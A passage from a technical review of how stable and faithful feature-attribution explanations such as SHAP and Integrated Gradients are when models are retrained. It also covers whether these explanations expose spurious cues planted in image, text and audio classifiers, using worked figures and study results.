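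The formula is very sensitive to small systematic differences. Suppose that the score of each of the 784 pixels in an MNIST image varies from image to image independently of the other pixels' scores, and that retraining shifts it up or down by a fifth of its standard deviation, in the same direction for every image. The two models' attributions for one image would then have a correlation of about 0.98, and an auditor would hardly see a difference. But the classifier can combine the evidence from all 784 pixels, so its accuracy would be 99.7% and the consistency 0.005. With a single feature and the same relative shift, the accuracy would be 54% and the consistency 0.92. Real pixels are correlated, so these numbers only illustrate how the result can depend on the number of features.

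The formula can also miss a complete reversal. If retraining flipped the sign of every score, and the scores were distributed symmetrically around zero, the classifier could not distinguish the two sets of attributions. The consistency would be 1 even though every explanation had been reversed, because the classifier receives one attribution at a time and does not compare the two models' attributions for the same image.

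Overfitting may also inflate $M$, which Watson and colleagues describe as the average training accuracy from ten-fold cross-validation. If this means accuracy on the attributions used to fit the classifier, $M$ can be high even when the two sets of attributions come from the same distribution, because a linear classifier can usually separate them perfectly when there are more pixels than attributions.

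Watson and colleagues wanted a sensitive measure because they considered measures such as cosine similarity unable to detect small but important changes. Their results are good evidence that retraining detectably changes the attributions, but not that it changes which features rank highest. The support vector machines' high score is unsurprising, since training one is a convex optimization problem and different runs should reach essentially the same solution.

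### Text classifiers with different starting weights

Top-k overlap is closer to what an auditor sees. Zafar, Donini and colleagues (2021), in *On the Lack of Robust Interpretability of Neural Text Classifiers*, used it on models that classify financial headlines, film reviews and short biographies. Each model had new layers on top of an encoder already trained on large amounts of text. Zafar and colleagues trained every model twice, with different random starting weights in the new layers only. Four datasets and four encoders gave 16 pairs of models. The two models in a pair gave the same label for 88 to 98% of the texts, and the researchers compared explanations only for those texts.

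The Jaccard index for the top quarter of the words and word fragments ranged from 0.35 to 0.82, depending on the pair and the explainer. Two random selections would score about 0.14. In one example, both models classified a film review as positive. The six highest-ranked entries by plain gradients were "substance", "rather", "at", "yarn", "coloring" and "movie" for the first model, and "heart", "suspense", "at", "yarn" and two fragments of "deftly" for the second. Two of the ten distinct entries appear in both lists, which gives a Jaccard index of 0.2.

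Zafar and colleagues then replaced the trained upper layers of one model with random ones and compared its attributions before and after.

| Explainer | Two trained models | Trained and untrained upper layers |
|---|---|---|
| Plain gradient | 0.68 | 0.69 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.67 | 0.64 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.56 | 0.50 |
| SHAP | 0.65 | 0.29 |

For plain gradients, a trained model agreed with an untrained version as well as it did with a second trained model. The untrained layers had learned nothing about the task, so much of this agreement must come from the encoder or the text itself. The comparison slightly favours the untrained version because it kept exactly the same encoder, while training could change the last two encoder layers differently in the two trained models. Even so, an overlap of 0.68 is weak evidence that two models have learned to use the same words. For SHAP, the overlap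 with the untrained version was less than half the overlap between trained models, so its attributions depended much more on what the upper layers had learned.

### Agreement that depends on the explainer

In a later experiment, the encoders differed as well. Ferrando, Gállego and Costa-jussà (2022), in *Measuring the Mixing of Contextual Information in the Transformer*, took ten models from MultiBERTs, a collection of copies of the language model BERT that differ only in their random starting weights. They trained all ten to tell positive from negative film reviews and compared the attributions for every pair of models. Attributions from gradient-based explainers were less consistent across models than those from ALTI, the method the paper introduces.

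A transformer such as BERT represents each word as a list of numbers, and each layer builds a word's new representation by combining information from all the words. ALTI estimates how much each word contributed to each new representation, which gives one matrix of contributions per layer. It then multiplies these matrices to trace the contributions from the last layer back to the original words.

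All the explainers examined the same ten models, so how much the attributions vary depends partly on the explainer. Results for the chest X-ray networks also suggest this, with a consistency of 0.33 for SHAP and 0.17 for Integrated Gradients. Gradient-based explainers may add noise or magnify small differences between models, and ALTI may miss differences that matter.

There is some evidence for each explanation. When Ferrando and colleagues deleted the words that ALTI ranked highest, the probability of the predicted class fell by 0.32 on average, compared with 0.20 to 0.22 for the gradient-based methods. ALTI therefore seems to find words that affect the prediction more. But it ignores the classifier that turns the last layer into a label. If two models had the same encoder and opposite classifiers, ALTI would give them identical attributions. Replacing the upper layers, which cut SHAP's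 overlap from 0.65 to 0.29, would also leave ALTI's attributions unchanged. Some of ALTI's agreement across seeds may therefore arise because it ignores part of the model.

The encoders in both experiments are much smaller than current language models, so the degree of overlap may not carry over to them.

### When retraining matters little

Retraining had little effect on the attributions in some of these experiments. On Adult, two networks shared more than four of their top five features. Black and colleagues also trained networks to classify images of bowel tissue, and the pixel scores of two such networks had a correlation of 0.92. Those networks started from weights already trained on ImageNet, so the seed probably affected only a small part of each model. Results were also mixed in the previous section's comparison of seeds, where the model's seed usually mattered more than SHAP's on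 the small datasets but not on the large ones.

A broader survey, *Are machine learning interpretations reliable?* (Gan, Zikry and Allen, 2025), found that instability is common. It retrained models on 100 random splits of each dataset, so the training data changed and not only the seed. It then compared which features mattered most across the whole dataset, using 14 ways of measuring importance. On one genetic dataset, the rankings from one method scored above 0.9 on a scale of agreement from 0 to 1, while all the others scored below 0.3. Rankings were generally more stable for models that predict a number than for models that predict a class. More accurate models did not have more stable rankings, so good test results don't indicate that explanations will stay the same after retraining.

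Averaging over people makes the ranking for a whole dataset more stable when only SHAP's random choices change, but it does not help in the same way after retraining. If the new model relies less on savings, the savings scores can fall for many people at once, which lowers the average.

Explanations that hold up after retraining on similar data can still fail on new data. *Measurable Does Not Imply Transportable* (Shabani Nia and Karkehabadi, 2026) used field trials of maize to study which weather and soil conditions explain how yield varies with the plants' genes. Explanations rebuilt from resampled data from the same period had a cosine similarity of 0.77 to 0.95 (1 means the same direction). The similarity between an explanation built on earlier years and one built on the following year was only 0.01 to 0.36 for 2020 to 2023. Explanations of the average yield at each site carried over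 much better, with a median similarity of 0.83.

### Noisy attributions or different models

When retraining changes a model's explanations, the attributions may be noisy, so that networks which work in much the same way receive different explanations. Or the attributions may be right, and the networks reach the same label by relying on different features. If the attributions are noisy, an auditor should get a better picture of all the networks by averaging the attributions over several retrained versions. If the networks really differ, that average describes none of them exactly, and an audit of one version may miss a fault that appears in the next.

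Watson and colleagues favour the second reading. They compared the layers of convolutional networks trained with different seeds and found that the final layers were similar but the earlier ones were not. This fits the idea that the networks reach the same answers in different ways. However, networks with different internal parts can also compute the same function, so dissimilar layers do not prove that the networks rely on different pixels. Watson and colleagues also show three X-rays on which two networks' attributions differ, partly in the lungs and heart and partly in the background, and suggest that each network may have learned its own spurious correlations. The maps are compatible with this, but they cannot show that either network uses the background.

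Brunet and colleagues provide better evidence because they removed the explainer's randomness from the comparison. For each of three credit and insurance datasets, they trained 100 models that differed only in their random seed. They then computed Shapley values for 1,000 people, using the same sampled coalitions and the same background rows for every model. Two models that computed the same function would therefore have got identical attributions.

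| Dataset | Different top three | A top-three feature changes sign | Different top five | A top-five feature changes sign |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UCI Credit Card | 51% | 2.3% | 67% | 9.3% |
| Give Me Some Credit | 36% | 2.4% | 47% | 10.4% |
| Safe Driver | 43% | 0.2% | 61% | 0.6% |

The figures are averages over pairs of models, and a top three counts as different if the features or their signs do not match. When the background was a single average applicant instead of a sample of 100 rows, the top three differed in 48 to 72% of comparisons. Signs changed much less often than the list of features did. On Safe Driver, retraining often changed which features a driver would see but hardly ever reversed the direction of a feature's effect.

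An auditor could not reliably use the predictions to identify the affected people. On UCI Credit Card and Safe Driver, agreement between the attributions was almost uncorrelated with agreement between the predicted probabilities. On Give Me Some Credit, the correlation was weak to moderate.

These results rule out the explainer's sampling as the source of the differences, so the retrained models must compute different functions. It is less clear whether they differ in a way that matters. A tiny difference between the models can reverse the order of two close scores. SHAP also evaluates the models on inputs that mix an applicant's values with other people's, and some of these combinations never occur in reality. Two models could agree on all realistic applicants and still receive different scores because they disagree on the unrealistic combinations.

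Plain gradients can exaggerate a difference even more. The functions $f(x) = x$ and $f(x) = x + 0.01 \sin(500x)$ never differ by more than 0.01, but the gradient of the first is always 1, while the gradient of the second swings between −4 and 6. Both gradients are correct, but the difference between them is noise to someone who wants to know what happens when an applicant's income rises by a realistic amount. Integrated Gradients from 0 to 1 gives 1 for the first function and 0.995 for the second.

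A more direct test would change the input and compare how the models' outputs change. Suppose network A's attribution ranks savings first and network B's ranks loan size first. An auditor could replace the applicant's savings with other realistic values in both networks, then do the same with the loan size. If changing savings moved A's output by 0.30 and B's by 0.05, and changing loan size did the reverse, the attributions would have revealed a real difference. If each change moved both outputs by about 0.20, the different rankings would be mostly noise. Zafar and colleagues and Ferrando and colleagues ran related deletion tests, but to judge how well an explainer works on one model at a time. To tell a real difference from noise, an auditor would also have to delete the words that rank highest for one model from the other model's input.

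Testing the networks on new data can also help. A network that relies on hospital markings should lose more accuracy at an unfamiliar hospital than one that relies on the lungs, even if both perform equally well on the original test set. If the networks whose attributions highlight the markings also lose the most accuracy, the attributions reflect a real difference in what the networks rely on. In the most controlled version of this test, the experimenter plants a cue in the training data and can then check how strongly each network depends on it before looking at any attribution.

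## Whether attributions reveal a spurious signal planted on purpose

To judge whether an attribution has exposed a shortcut, researchers need to know which shortcut the model uses. With real data, nobody knows this for certain. Zech and colleagues, for example, could show that their pneumonia network behaved as if it used the hospital, but not which pixels it relied on. Researchers can avoid this problem by planting a cue in the training data, confirming from the model's behaviour that it relies on the cue, and then checking whether the attributions show it.

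### Confirming that the model relies on the cue

The behavioural check matters because a model may not use a cue even when it predicts the label perfectly. Bolaños, Ferrer and Fuentes (2026), in *Uncovering shortcut learning in audio classifiers by discovering recurring concepts*, trained sound classifiers on clips in which the target sound always occurred with an unrelated one. A classifier trained to recognize applause on clips that also contained laughter did worse when the laughter was absent. But one trained to recognize dogs on clips that also contained a clock did just as well without the clock. An attribution that gave the clock no weight would therefore be right, but an experimenter who had skipped the check would count it as a failure.

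Ordinary test accuracy cannot replace this check. *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (2026) notes that validation and test data often contain the same spurious correlations as the training data, so a model that uses a shortcut scores well on all of them. The check needs inputs where the cue points to the wrong label.

The same idea works for cues that nobody planted. The screening test in *UNMASK* (2026) uses texts that contain a suspected cue but belong to a different class from the one the cue suggests. It measures how often the classifier still predicts the suggested class and compares this with the rate for texts without the cue. A significantly higher rate with the cue is evidence that the classifier relies on it.

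### A planted background

Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2020), in *Debugging Tests for Model Explanations*, planted a spurious cue in photographs by placing every bird in front of a sky and every dog in front of a bamboo forest. They then trained a convolutional network to tell birds from dogs. On pictures of sky or bamboo with no animal in them, the network still predicted the animal paired with that background 97% of the time.

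Adebayo and colleagues compared the maps from 15 explainers with an ideal map that gives all the credit to the background and none to the animal. The structural similarity (SSIM) was between 0.44 and 0.70 for 13 of the explainers and below 0.08 for the other two, compared with near zero for random noise. They also used a more lenient version, which weights the ideal map by the attribution for the same background without the animal. All 15 explainers then scored between 0.78 and 0.98.

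The lenient version is easier because it partly compares each explainer with itself. VarGrad, which measures how much the gradient varies across noisy copies of the image, scored 0.08 on the strict version and 0.98 on the lenient one, so a high lenient score does not mean the map covers most of the background. The strict scores still show that most of the maps overlapped with the planted cue, but participants in an accompanying user study remained unsure whether to reject the model.

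The ideal map may not have been the right standard. Zhou, Booth and colleagues (2021), in *Do Feature Attribution Methods Correctly Attribute Features?*, trained a network on the same data and found that it could reach high accuracy from the background alone or from the animal alone. The 97% therefore shows that the background was enough for the network, but the network may also have used the animals. A map that credited both could be faithful and would still lose points. Zhou and colleagues also note that a dog-shaped hole in the background reveals that the animal is a dog, so even a map that leaves out the animal perfectly could come from a network that uses its outline.

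### Forcing the model to use the cue

Zhou and colleagues avoided these problems by making the rest of the image useless for predicting the label. They kept each image's original label with probability $r$ and flipped it otherwise. The expected accuracy of a model that uses only the original content is then at most $r$ or $1 - r$, whichever is larger. With $r = 0.5$, the labels are random and this limit is 50%. They then added a cue to every image with a positive label, so a model with 95% accuracy must be using the cue.

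The absence of a cue can be informative too. If positive images have a watermark at the top and negative images have one at the bottom, a model may classify an image as negative because its top edge is empty. A faithful map could then highlight the empty edge. Zhou and colleagues therefore define the region $R$ to include every place where the cue for either class can appear, and measure the share of the total attribution that falls inside it:

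$$\text{share}(R) = \frac{\sum_{i \in R} |\phi_i|}{\sum_{i=1}^{d} |\phi_i|}$$

For a nearly perfect model with $r = 0.5$, this share should be close to 1.

Zhou and colleagues trained 100 networks to distinguish pairs of similar bird species. Each network's images contained one of five planted cues: blurred edges, a darkened centre, a stripe of shifted colours, a stripe of noise or a watermark. About 70% of the networks reached an accuracy above 95%, and the team explained these with plain gradients, SmoothGrad, Grad-CAM, LIME and SHAP. No method consistently put close to 100% of its attribution in the cue's region. SHAP did best, averaging 69%, but the regions covered 40% of the image on average, so a random map would score 40%.

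A person looking at the map might find the region more easily than the 69% suggests. If 40% of the pixels hold 69% of the attribution, the average pixel inside the region scores (69/40) ÷ (31/60), or about 3.3 times as high as the average pixel outside. The remaining 31% can be spread thinly over many irrelevant pixels without hiding the region. But SHAP's results depended strongly on the type of cue, and it worked better on the more visible ones, which an auditor might notice without help. The presence of a watermark also showed up better than its absence, so a map could mislead an auditor about why an image received a negative label.

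Zhou and colleagues also tried values of $r$ above 0.5, which let a model use both the cue and the original content. The Shapley formula gives the smallest share of credit that the cue should then receive. Treat the cue and the rest of the image as two players, and let the payoff be the model's accuracy. A perfect model has an accuracy of 1 with the cue, 0.5 with no information and some value $a$, at most $r$, with only the original content. The cue's score is

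$$\phi_{\text{cue}} = ½(1 - 0.5) + ½(1 - a) = 0.75 - ½a$$

The two scores add up to 0.5, so the cue's share of the credit is $1.5 - a$, which is at least $1.5 - r$. With $r = 0.8$, for example, the cue should get at least 70%.

SHAP's share for the watermark fell as $r$ rose, as expected. There was no such trend for the other cues, even though SHAP approximates Shapley values. However, SHAP divides up the model's output for one image, while this calculation divides up its accuracy over many images.

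### A cue that shows in one training run

Zhou and colleagues also planted a cue in beer reviews. They gave each review a random label and changed all the articles in its first half to "a" or "the", depending on the label. The articles in the second half carried no information about the label. The researchers looked at attention weights, which determine how strongly the model draws on each word. Researchers have sometimes used these weights as attributions. Every model was more than 97% accurate, so all of them must have used the articles in the first half.

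In the first model they trained, almost all the attention went to those articles. But over 11 training runs, the average share was only 15.9%, with a standard deviation of 25.7 percentage points. One run at about 93% and ten at about 8% would give these figures. Someone who saw only the first model would have found the cue immediately, but could easily have missed it in one of the others. Researchers dispute whether attention weights count as attributions, so SHAP or Integrated Gradients might not vary in the same way.

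### A hospital tag, a stripe and a blur

In the experiments so far, the researchers knew what to look for, but an auditor often does not. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) tested both situations in *Post Hoc Explanations May Be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*. They planted a hospital tag with the letters "MGH", a pair of vertical stripes or a blurred background. In their main task, a network sorts X-rays of children's hands into five bone-age stages, from infancy to post-puberty. The planted cue always marked the pre-puberty class. They repeated the tests with knee X-rays, graded for arthritis, and with photographs of ten dog breeds.

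To confirm that a model relied on a cue, they calculated a spurious score. It uses images without the cue that the model does not assign to the marked class $j$, and gives the probability that the model moves such an image to class $j$ when the cue is added:

$$\text{spurious score} = P\bigl[f(x \text{ with cue}) = j \;\big|\; f(x) \neq j\bigr]$$

Suppose a model puts 150 X-rays into classes other than pre-puberty. If adding the tag moves 135 of them to pre-puberty, the score is 0.90. Adebayo and colleagues called a model spurious if its score for one of the cues was above 0.85, and normal if its scores for all three cues and all classes were below 0.1. Their results therefore don't cover models with scores in between, such as 0.5, though many real shortcuts may fall in that range.

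They used SSIM to compare the maps in several ways.

| Measure | First map | Second map | Meaning of a high value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Known signal | Spurious model, image with the cue | Ideal map showing only the cue | The map shows a cue that the model uses |
| Unknown signal | Spurious model, image without the cue | Normal model, same image | The auditor gets no warning |
| False alarm | Normal model, image with the cue | Spurious model, same image | The normal model looks spurious |
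| False alarm against the ideal map | Normal model, image with the cue | Ideal map showing only the cue | The map shows a cue that the model ignores |

The next table gives the average results for bone age. Guided Backprop is a variant of the gradient that discards negative values as it works backwards through the network.

| Cue and measure | Gradient | SmoothGrad | Integrated Gradients | Guided Backprop |
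|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tag, known signal | 0.65 | 0.66 | 0.67 | 0.81 |
| Tag, unknown signal | 0.37 | 0.39 | 0.35 | 0.75 |
| Tag, false alarm | 0.51 | 0.55 | 0.53 | 0.68 |
| Tag, false alarm against the ideal map | 0.56 | 0.53 | 0.46 | 0.61 |
| Blur, known signal | 0.21 | 0.20 | 0.19 | 0.13 |
| Blur, unknown signal | 0.28 | 0.29 | 0.24 | 0.64 |
| Blur, false alarm | 0.48 | 0.49 | 0.47 | 0.51 |

The maps showed the tag fairly well when the auditor knew about it and looked at images that contained it. Adebayo and colleagues report similar findings for the stripes. The maps did much worse on the blur, with values of 0.13 to 0.21 for bone age and no more than 0.35 in the other tasks. Even a perfect heatmap could show the auditor only that the background matters, not that the blur is the reason.

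The figures for blur need confirmation, because another table in the appendix gives values of 0.49 to 0.92 for what appears to be the same comparison. Adebayo and colleagues do not define that table's row labels. Zhou and colleagues did find that less visible cues caused difficulty, which is consistent with the lower figures.

False alarms are a more serious problem for an auditor who sees the tag highlighted. Normal models hardly ever changed their prediction when the tag was added, yet their maps still resembled the ideal map of the tag. Comparing this similarity with the known-signal measure shows that the maps depended little on whether the model used the tag. For plain gradients on dog breeds, the maps of normal models were closer to the ideal map (0.76) than those of spurious models (0.71). Across all explainers and tasks, the spurious models' score minus the normal models' score ranged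 from −0.05 to 0.21. *Benchmarking Attribution Methods with Relative Feature Importance* (2019) had earlier built models with known differences in feature importance and found that some explainers were more likely than others to overstate a feature's importance.

Guided Backprop had the highest score for the known tag, but also the highest false-alarm scores. In the 2020 experiments, its maps hardly changed when Adebayo and colleagues replaced the upper layers of a trained network with random weights. That may explain both results, since an explainer that is insensitive to much of what the network has learned may highlight a prominent tag whether or not the network uses it.

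### A comparison without a baseline

The unknown-signal measure comes closest to an auditor's usual problem, because the auditor has only images without the cue. Adebayo and colleagues conclude that the maps do not reveal a model's reliance on an unknown tag or stripe. Participants in their user study who had not been told about the cues also did not conclusively reject the spurious models.

But the scores do not clearly support this conclusion. In the bone-age test with the tag, the maps of spurious and normal models had a similarity of only 0.35 to 0.39 for three of the four explainers. By the same paper's rule of thumb, values from 0.2 to 0.4 indicate weak visual similarity. The maps therefore differed considerably, which leaves the question of why.

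The measure compares two networks from separate training runs, so some or all of the difference could come from retraining alone. Comparing two normal models would show how much. If their similarity were also about 0.37, planting the tag would have had no measurable effect on maps of ordinary images. If it were 0.80, planting the tag would have changed those maps a great deal, even though the images did not contain it.

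Adebayo and colleagues do not report this baseline. They trained five models of each type with different seeds and averaged the results, so they could have compared ten pairs of normal models in each set of five. Their standard errors are small, at most 0.035 for the tag in the bone-age task, so the averages are precise, but that precision does not show where the difference comes from.

The 2020 paper contains a partial substitute. In a test of labelling errors, Adebayo and colleagues compared maps of the same image from two networks, one trained on it with the correct label and the other with the wrong one. The similarity ranged from 0.73 to 0.99, depending on the explainer. If maps from two normal bone-age models were this similar, a value of 0.37 would mean that the tag had a large effect. However, these figures may not apply here, because the task and the network were different and SSIM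 depends on how the maps are scaled.

Even with a proper baseline, low similarity between the maps of spurious and normal models would not guarantee that an auditor notices the spurious signal. An auditor usually has only one model and no normal version to compare it with, so the map itself would have to look suspicious. High similarity is easier to interpret, because an auditor has little to notice when the maps are almost identical.

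The missing baseline also affects the main false-alarm measure, because that measure compares two separately trained models. Comparing a normal model's map with the ideal map gives better evidence of false alarms, because the missing baseline does not affect that comparison.

### Telling two groups of models apart

Cardozo, Islas Montero and colleagues (2022), in *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)*, replied with a test that accounts for differences between training runs. For each cue, they trained 100 models that relied on it and 100 that did not, all with different starting weights. They then trained a classifier on explanations from 70 models in each group to identify a model's group from a single explanation. They tested it on explanations from the remaining 30 models in each group. If differences between training runs had hidden the cue's effect, the classifier would have been right only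 about half the time.

The models classified simple shapes from two artificial image collections, dSprites and 3dshapes. The cue was a small square in the corner, a vertical stripe, or random noise over the whole image. Integrated Gradients produced the heatmaps. The table shows the classifier's accuracy, where 0.50 is chance level.

| Planted cue | dSprites, all images | dSprites, marked class without the cue | dSprites, other classes without the cue | 3dshapes, all images |
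|---|---|---|---|---|
| Square | 0.80 | 0.84 | 0.59 | 1.00 |
| Stripe | 0.83 | 0.90 | 0.69 | 1.00 |
| Noise | 0.72 | 0.86 | 0.61 | 0.99 |

The heatmaps therefore contained information about the cue even when the image did not. This is partly expected for the marked class, since a model may respond to the place where the cue would normally be. Above-chance accuracy on the other classes is more surprising. On 3dshapes, the classifier was at least 98% accurate even for these images, although Cardozo and colleagues saw no obvious sign of the cue in the heatmaps.

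They also tested the older measures with artificial explainers. An ideal explainer highlighted the stripe or its usual position when the model relied on the stripe, and the shape otherwise. A random explainer produced only noise. The classifier was right 82% of the time with the ideal explainer and 51% with the random one. The known-signal measure gave the random explainer 0.965, close to the ideal explainer's 1.000. The unknown-signal measure gave them 0.996 and 0.991. These high values alone would not reveal that one of the explainers contained no information.

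The way SSIM works may explain this. Take two unrelated noise maps with the same mean and the same variance $s^2$. Their covariance is close to zero, so the SSIM formula reduces to

$$\text{SSIM} \approx \frac{b}{2s^2 + b}$$

A common choice for maps with values between 0 and 1 is $b = 0.0009$. The similarity is then 0.04 if the standard deviation $s$ is 0.1, but 0.998 if $s$ is 0.001, although the maps have nothing in common in either case. The earlier result that random images score almost zero therefore depends on the contrast of the images, and a rule of thumb for "weak" or "high" similarity may fail when another study scales its maps differently.

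On the real heatmaps from 3dshapes, the unknown-signal measure ranged from 0.81 to 0.85, which counts as high similarity by that rule. Yet the classifier could distinguish the two groups of models almost perfectly. Two heatmaps can score as similar on SSIM and still differ in a small, consistent way that reveals the cue.

This is much weaker than showing that an auditor could find the cue. The classifier learned from 140 models whose group was known, all with the same cue, and an auditor facing an unknown fault has no such collection. The images are also far simpler than X-rays, and Cardozo and colleagues chose the strength of each cue to make the models rely on it as much as possible. The classifier may also respond to side effects of training on altered images. For instance, training on noisy images could change a model's gradients everywhere, in ways that have little to do with how much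 it relies on the noise.

### Tests from 2025 and 2026

In newer experiments, researchers also audit narrow, single-task classifiers, so the results do not show what attributions would reveal about a general-purpose language model. But the researchers have moved away from judging one attribution map at a time.

*Training Feature Attribution for Vision Models* (2025) shows how a single attribution map can miss a spurious signal. A network learned to recognize sheep by a patch planted in the training images. Grad-CAM could not reveal the patch from a misclassified test image that did not contain it. The paper proposes tracing the prediction back to the training images that influenced it most, and then to the regions within them.

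Another approach is to combine the maps of many images. *Aggregating Local Saliency Maps for Semi-Global Explainable Image Classification* (2025) divides each image into meaningful segments and records the average attribution in each one. A shortcut that appears in different places is hard to spot by looking at heatmaps one at a time, but it can stand out in a table that groups the segments by what they show. The method found planted shortcuts even when only a small fraction of the images contained them.

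Cues that people cannot see require a different comparison. *Localising Shortcut Learning in Pixel Space via Ordinal Scoring Correlations* (Achara, Triantafillou and colleagues, 2025) studies whether image classifiers use features linked to a person's sex. The method divides each image into regions, ranks them by average attribution and takes each region's median rank over the test set. It does this for the model under audit, a model trained on balanced data and a model that predicts sex. Similar rankings for the audited model and the sex predictor, after accounting for the balanced model's ranking, suggest a shortcut.

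Achara and colleagues tested the method on celebrity photographs, chest X-rays and brain scans. The correlations were stable across seeds and varied with how strongly sex predicted the label in the training data. The balanced model also provides a reference that an auditor with a single model lacks. But the auditor must already suspect that the model relies on sex, have the data to train two more models and accept evidence that is only correlational.

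Bolaños and colleagues tried to get a system to name the cue without telling it what to look for. They masked short segments of each sound clip to find those that affected the classifier most, kept the top 10% and silenced the rest. Six audio-language models described what remained. A language model then condensed the descriptions of 30 clips per class into a few recurring concepts, and a concept counted only if at least three of the audio models supported it.

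The table shows the results for classifiers that had learned the target sound together with the planted one. Recall here is the average of the classifier's accuracy on target clips and its accuracy on other clips.

| Target and planted sound | Recall with the planted sound | Recall without it | Concept pointing to the planted sound |
|---|---|---|---|
| Applause and laughter | 0.94 | 0.87 | "Laughter" |
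| Car and male speech | 0.90 | 0.77 | "Male speech" |
| Liquid and female speech | 0.85 | 0.58 | "Speaking" |
| Bird and wind | 0.89 | 0.71 | "Continuous sound" |
| Dog and clock | 0.79 | 0.80 | None |

Recall fell significantly for every pair except dogs and clocks. The system clearly named three of the four learned shortcuts but described the fourth, wind, only vaguely. It correctly reported no clock for the classifier that had not learned to use one.

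None of the planted sounds appeared among the concepts for the classifiers trained on clean data. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because the clips used to explain those classifiers apparently did not contain the planted sounds. A caption can mention laughter because the clip contains it, even if the explainer picked the segments at random. The clock is the only control for this, and it may be harder to hear in a short segment than a voice. Explaining the clean classifiers on clips with laughter would show whether the concept appears because the classifier uses laughter or only because the clip contains it.

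## Whether the variation between runs is what hides the spurious signal

Attributions vary between runs, and auditors who rely on them can miss a planted cue. These two facts do not establish that the variation causes the misses, because the auditors might have missed the cue even if the attributions had been stable.

### What the claim requires

For the claim to hold in a particular audit, all of the following must be true:

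- The model relies on the cue, as a test of its behaviour would confirm.
- On average, the cue scores higher in models that rely on it than in models that do not.
- The scores vary so much that one attribution of a model that relies on the cue often looks like an attribution of a clean model.
- The low scores are errors. If a retrained model gives the cue a low score because it relies on it less, the auditor has missed nothing.
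- The auditor would recognize the cue as a problem on seeing it near the top of the list.

These requirements are often not met. In the X-ray and dog-breed experiments of Adebayo and colleagues, the maps of a cue were similar whether or not the model used it, so there was little for the variation to hide. The beer-review experiment by Zhou and colleagues comes closest to meeting the requirements. Every model relied on the planted articles, so a low share of attention on them was misleading. Even there, stability might not have helped, because an auditor who saw the average share of 15.9% every time might not have found it suspicious.

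### How much the variation can hide

Suppose a cue's score averages 0.10 in clean models and 0.16 in models that rely on it. In both groups, the scores are normally distributed across retraining runs with a standard deviation of 0.06. An auditor who accepts false alarms for 5% of clean models must set the threshold at 0.10 + 1.645 × 0.06 = 0.199. A model that relies on the cue exceeds this threshold only about 26% of the time. Averaging the scores of nine retrained models reduces the standard deviation to 0.06/√9 = 0.02 and the threshold to 0.133, and the auditor detects the reliance about 91% of the time.

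The benefit depends on the gap between the two groups. The table keeps the clean average at 0.10 and the false-alarm rate at 5%.

| Average score in models that rely on the cue | Detection from one model | Detection from the average of nine |
|---|---|---|
| 0.16 | 26% | 91% |
| 0.13 | 13% | 44% |
| 0.10 | 5% | 5% |
| 0.07 | 1.6% | 0.1% |

If the explainer scores the cue the same in models that rely on it and models that don't, no amount of averaging over runs will help detect it. If the explainer scores the cue lower in the models that rely on it, averaging makes detection even less likely.

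Scores from nine retrained models also measure the training procedure rather than the one model that the lender or hospital deployed. The same average of 0.16 and standard deviation of 0.06 would arise if half of the retrained models ignored the cue and always scored 0.10, while the other half relied on it heavily and always scored 0.22. The auditor would still suspect a problem from the average, but could not tell whether the deployed model had it. In this case, the deployed model's own score would always show whether it relied on the cue.

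Variation between reruns is easier to deal with because the auditor can rerun the explainer on the deployed model. If all the variation in the example came from the explainer's sampling, averaging nine reruns would raise detection from 26% to 91%. If half the variance came from sampling and half from retraining, even unlimited reruns would raise detection only to 41%.

### Stable attributions that mislead

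Instability does not seem to be the main obstacle to reliable attributions. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) proves that removing it is not enough for a large family of explainers, those that are complete and linear. An explainer is complete if its scores add up to the difference between the model's output for the input and its average output on the background data. It is linear if, when the model is a sum of separate functions, one per feature, each feature's score depends only on its own function and background values. SHAP and Integrated Gradients have both properties.

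The theorem concerns a user who sees a feature's score and has to decide whether the model's output changes when that feature moves within a certain distance of its current value. Sensitivity is the probability that the user correctly recognizes a model that responds, and specificity is the probability that the user correctly recognizes one that does not. Both refer to the worst case among all the models in question. For any way of reading the scores,

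$$\text{specificity} \le 1 - \text{sensitivity}$$

A coin toss achieves 0.5 on both and so already reaches this limit.

The theorem has two conditions. The feature must take a continuous range of values around the input, with some of the background data outside the interval the user is asking about. The range of possible models must also be wide enough to combine the behaviours in question inside the interval with piecewise linear behaviour outside it. Neural networks of moderate size usually meet this second condition, but linear models do not, and for them the scores reveal how the model behaves.

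A model with one feature shows how the proof works. Let the input be $x = 0$ and the only background row $x = 1$, so the score is $f(0) - f(1)$. The three models below follow a straight line between $x = 0.2$ and $x = 1$.

| Model | Output for $x$ between −0.2 and 0.2 | Output at $x = 1$ | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| B | $x$ | 0 | 0 |
| C | 0 | −1 | 1 |

A and B both get a score of 0, even though B responds to small changes in the feature and A does not. C does not respond to small changes and gets a score of 1. Nothing in the calculation is random, so every rerun would give the same scores.

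The theorem is less damaging for some audits than it sounds. It concerns changes near the input, while many shortcuts are tags that are present or absent. If an auditor wants to know what happens when the feature goes from 0 to 1, each of the three scores in the table gives the right answer. The theorem is also a worst-case result, and training may rarely produce the models it describes.

Bilodeau and colleagues also trained ten networks with different seeds on each of eight datasets and explained 20 test examples per network. They measured a feature's effect by moving it up to 10% of its range in each direction and recording how much the network's output varied. They then checked whether the features with large explanation scores were the ones with the most effect. SHAP and Integrated Gradients were close to random guessing in almost all experiments. Plain gradients, SmoothGrad and LIME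 did better on some tabular datasets, but every method was close to guessing on images.

Instability cannot explain all of these failures. Integrated Gradients used fixed baselines, so rerunning it gave the same scores. The researchers also compared each score with the behaviour of the network it explained, so differences between retrained networks did not affect the comparison. The image results are weaker evidence about shortcuts, because the researchers tested individual pixels and a hospital tag covers many.

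Changing the features and observing the output does work, although it can take many evaluations. Bilodeau and colleagues consider ten pixels where a watermark might appear, in a model whose output cannot change faster than its input. About 20,000 evaluations are enough to test whether a 5% change in those pixels moves the output by more than 1%, with no false alarms and a detection rate above 90%.

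### Smoother maps and persistent preferences

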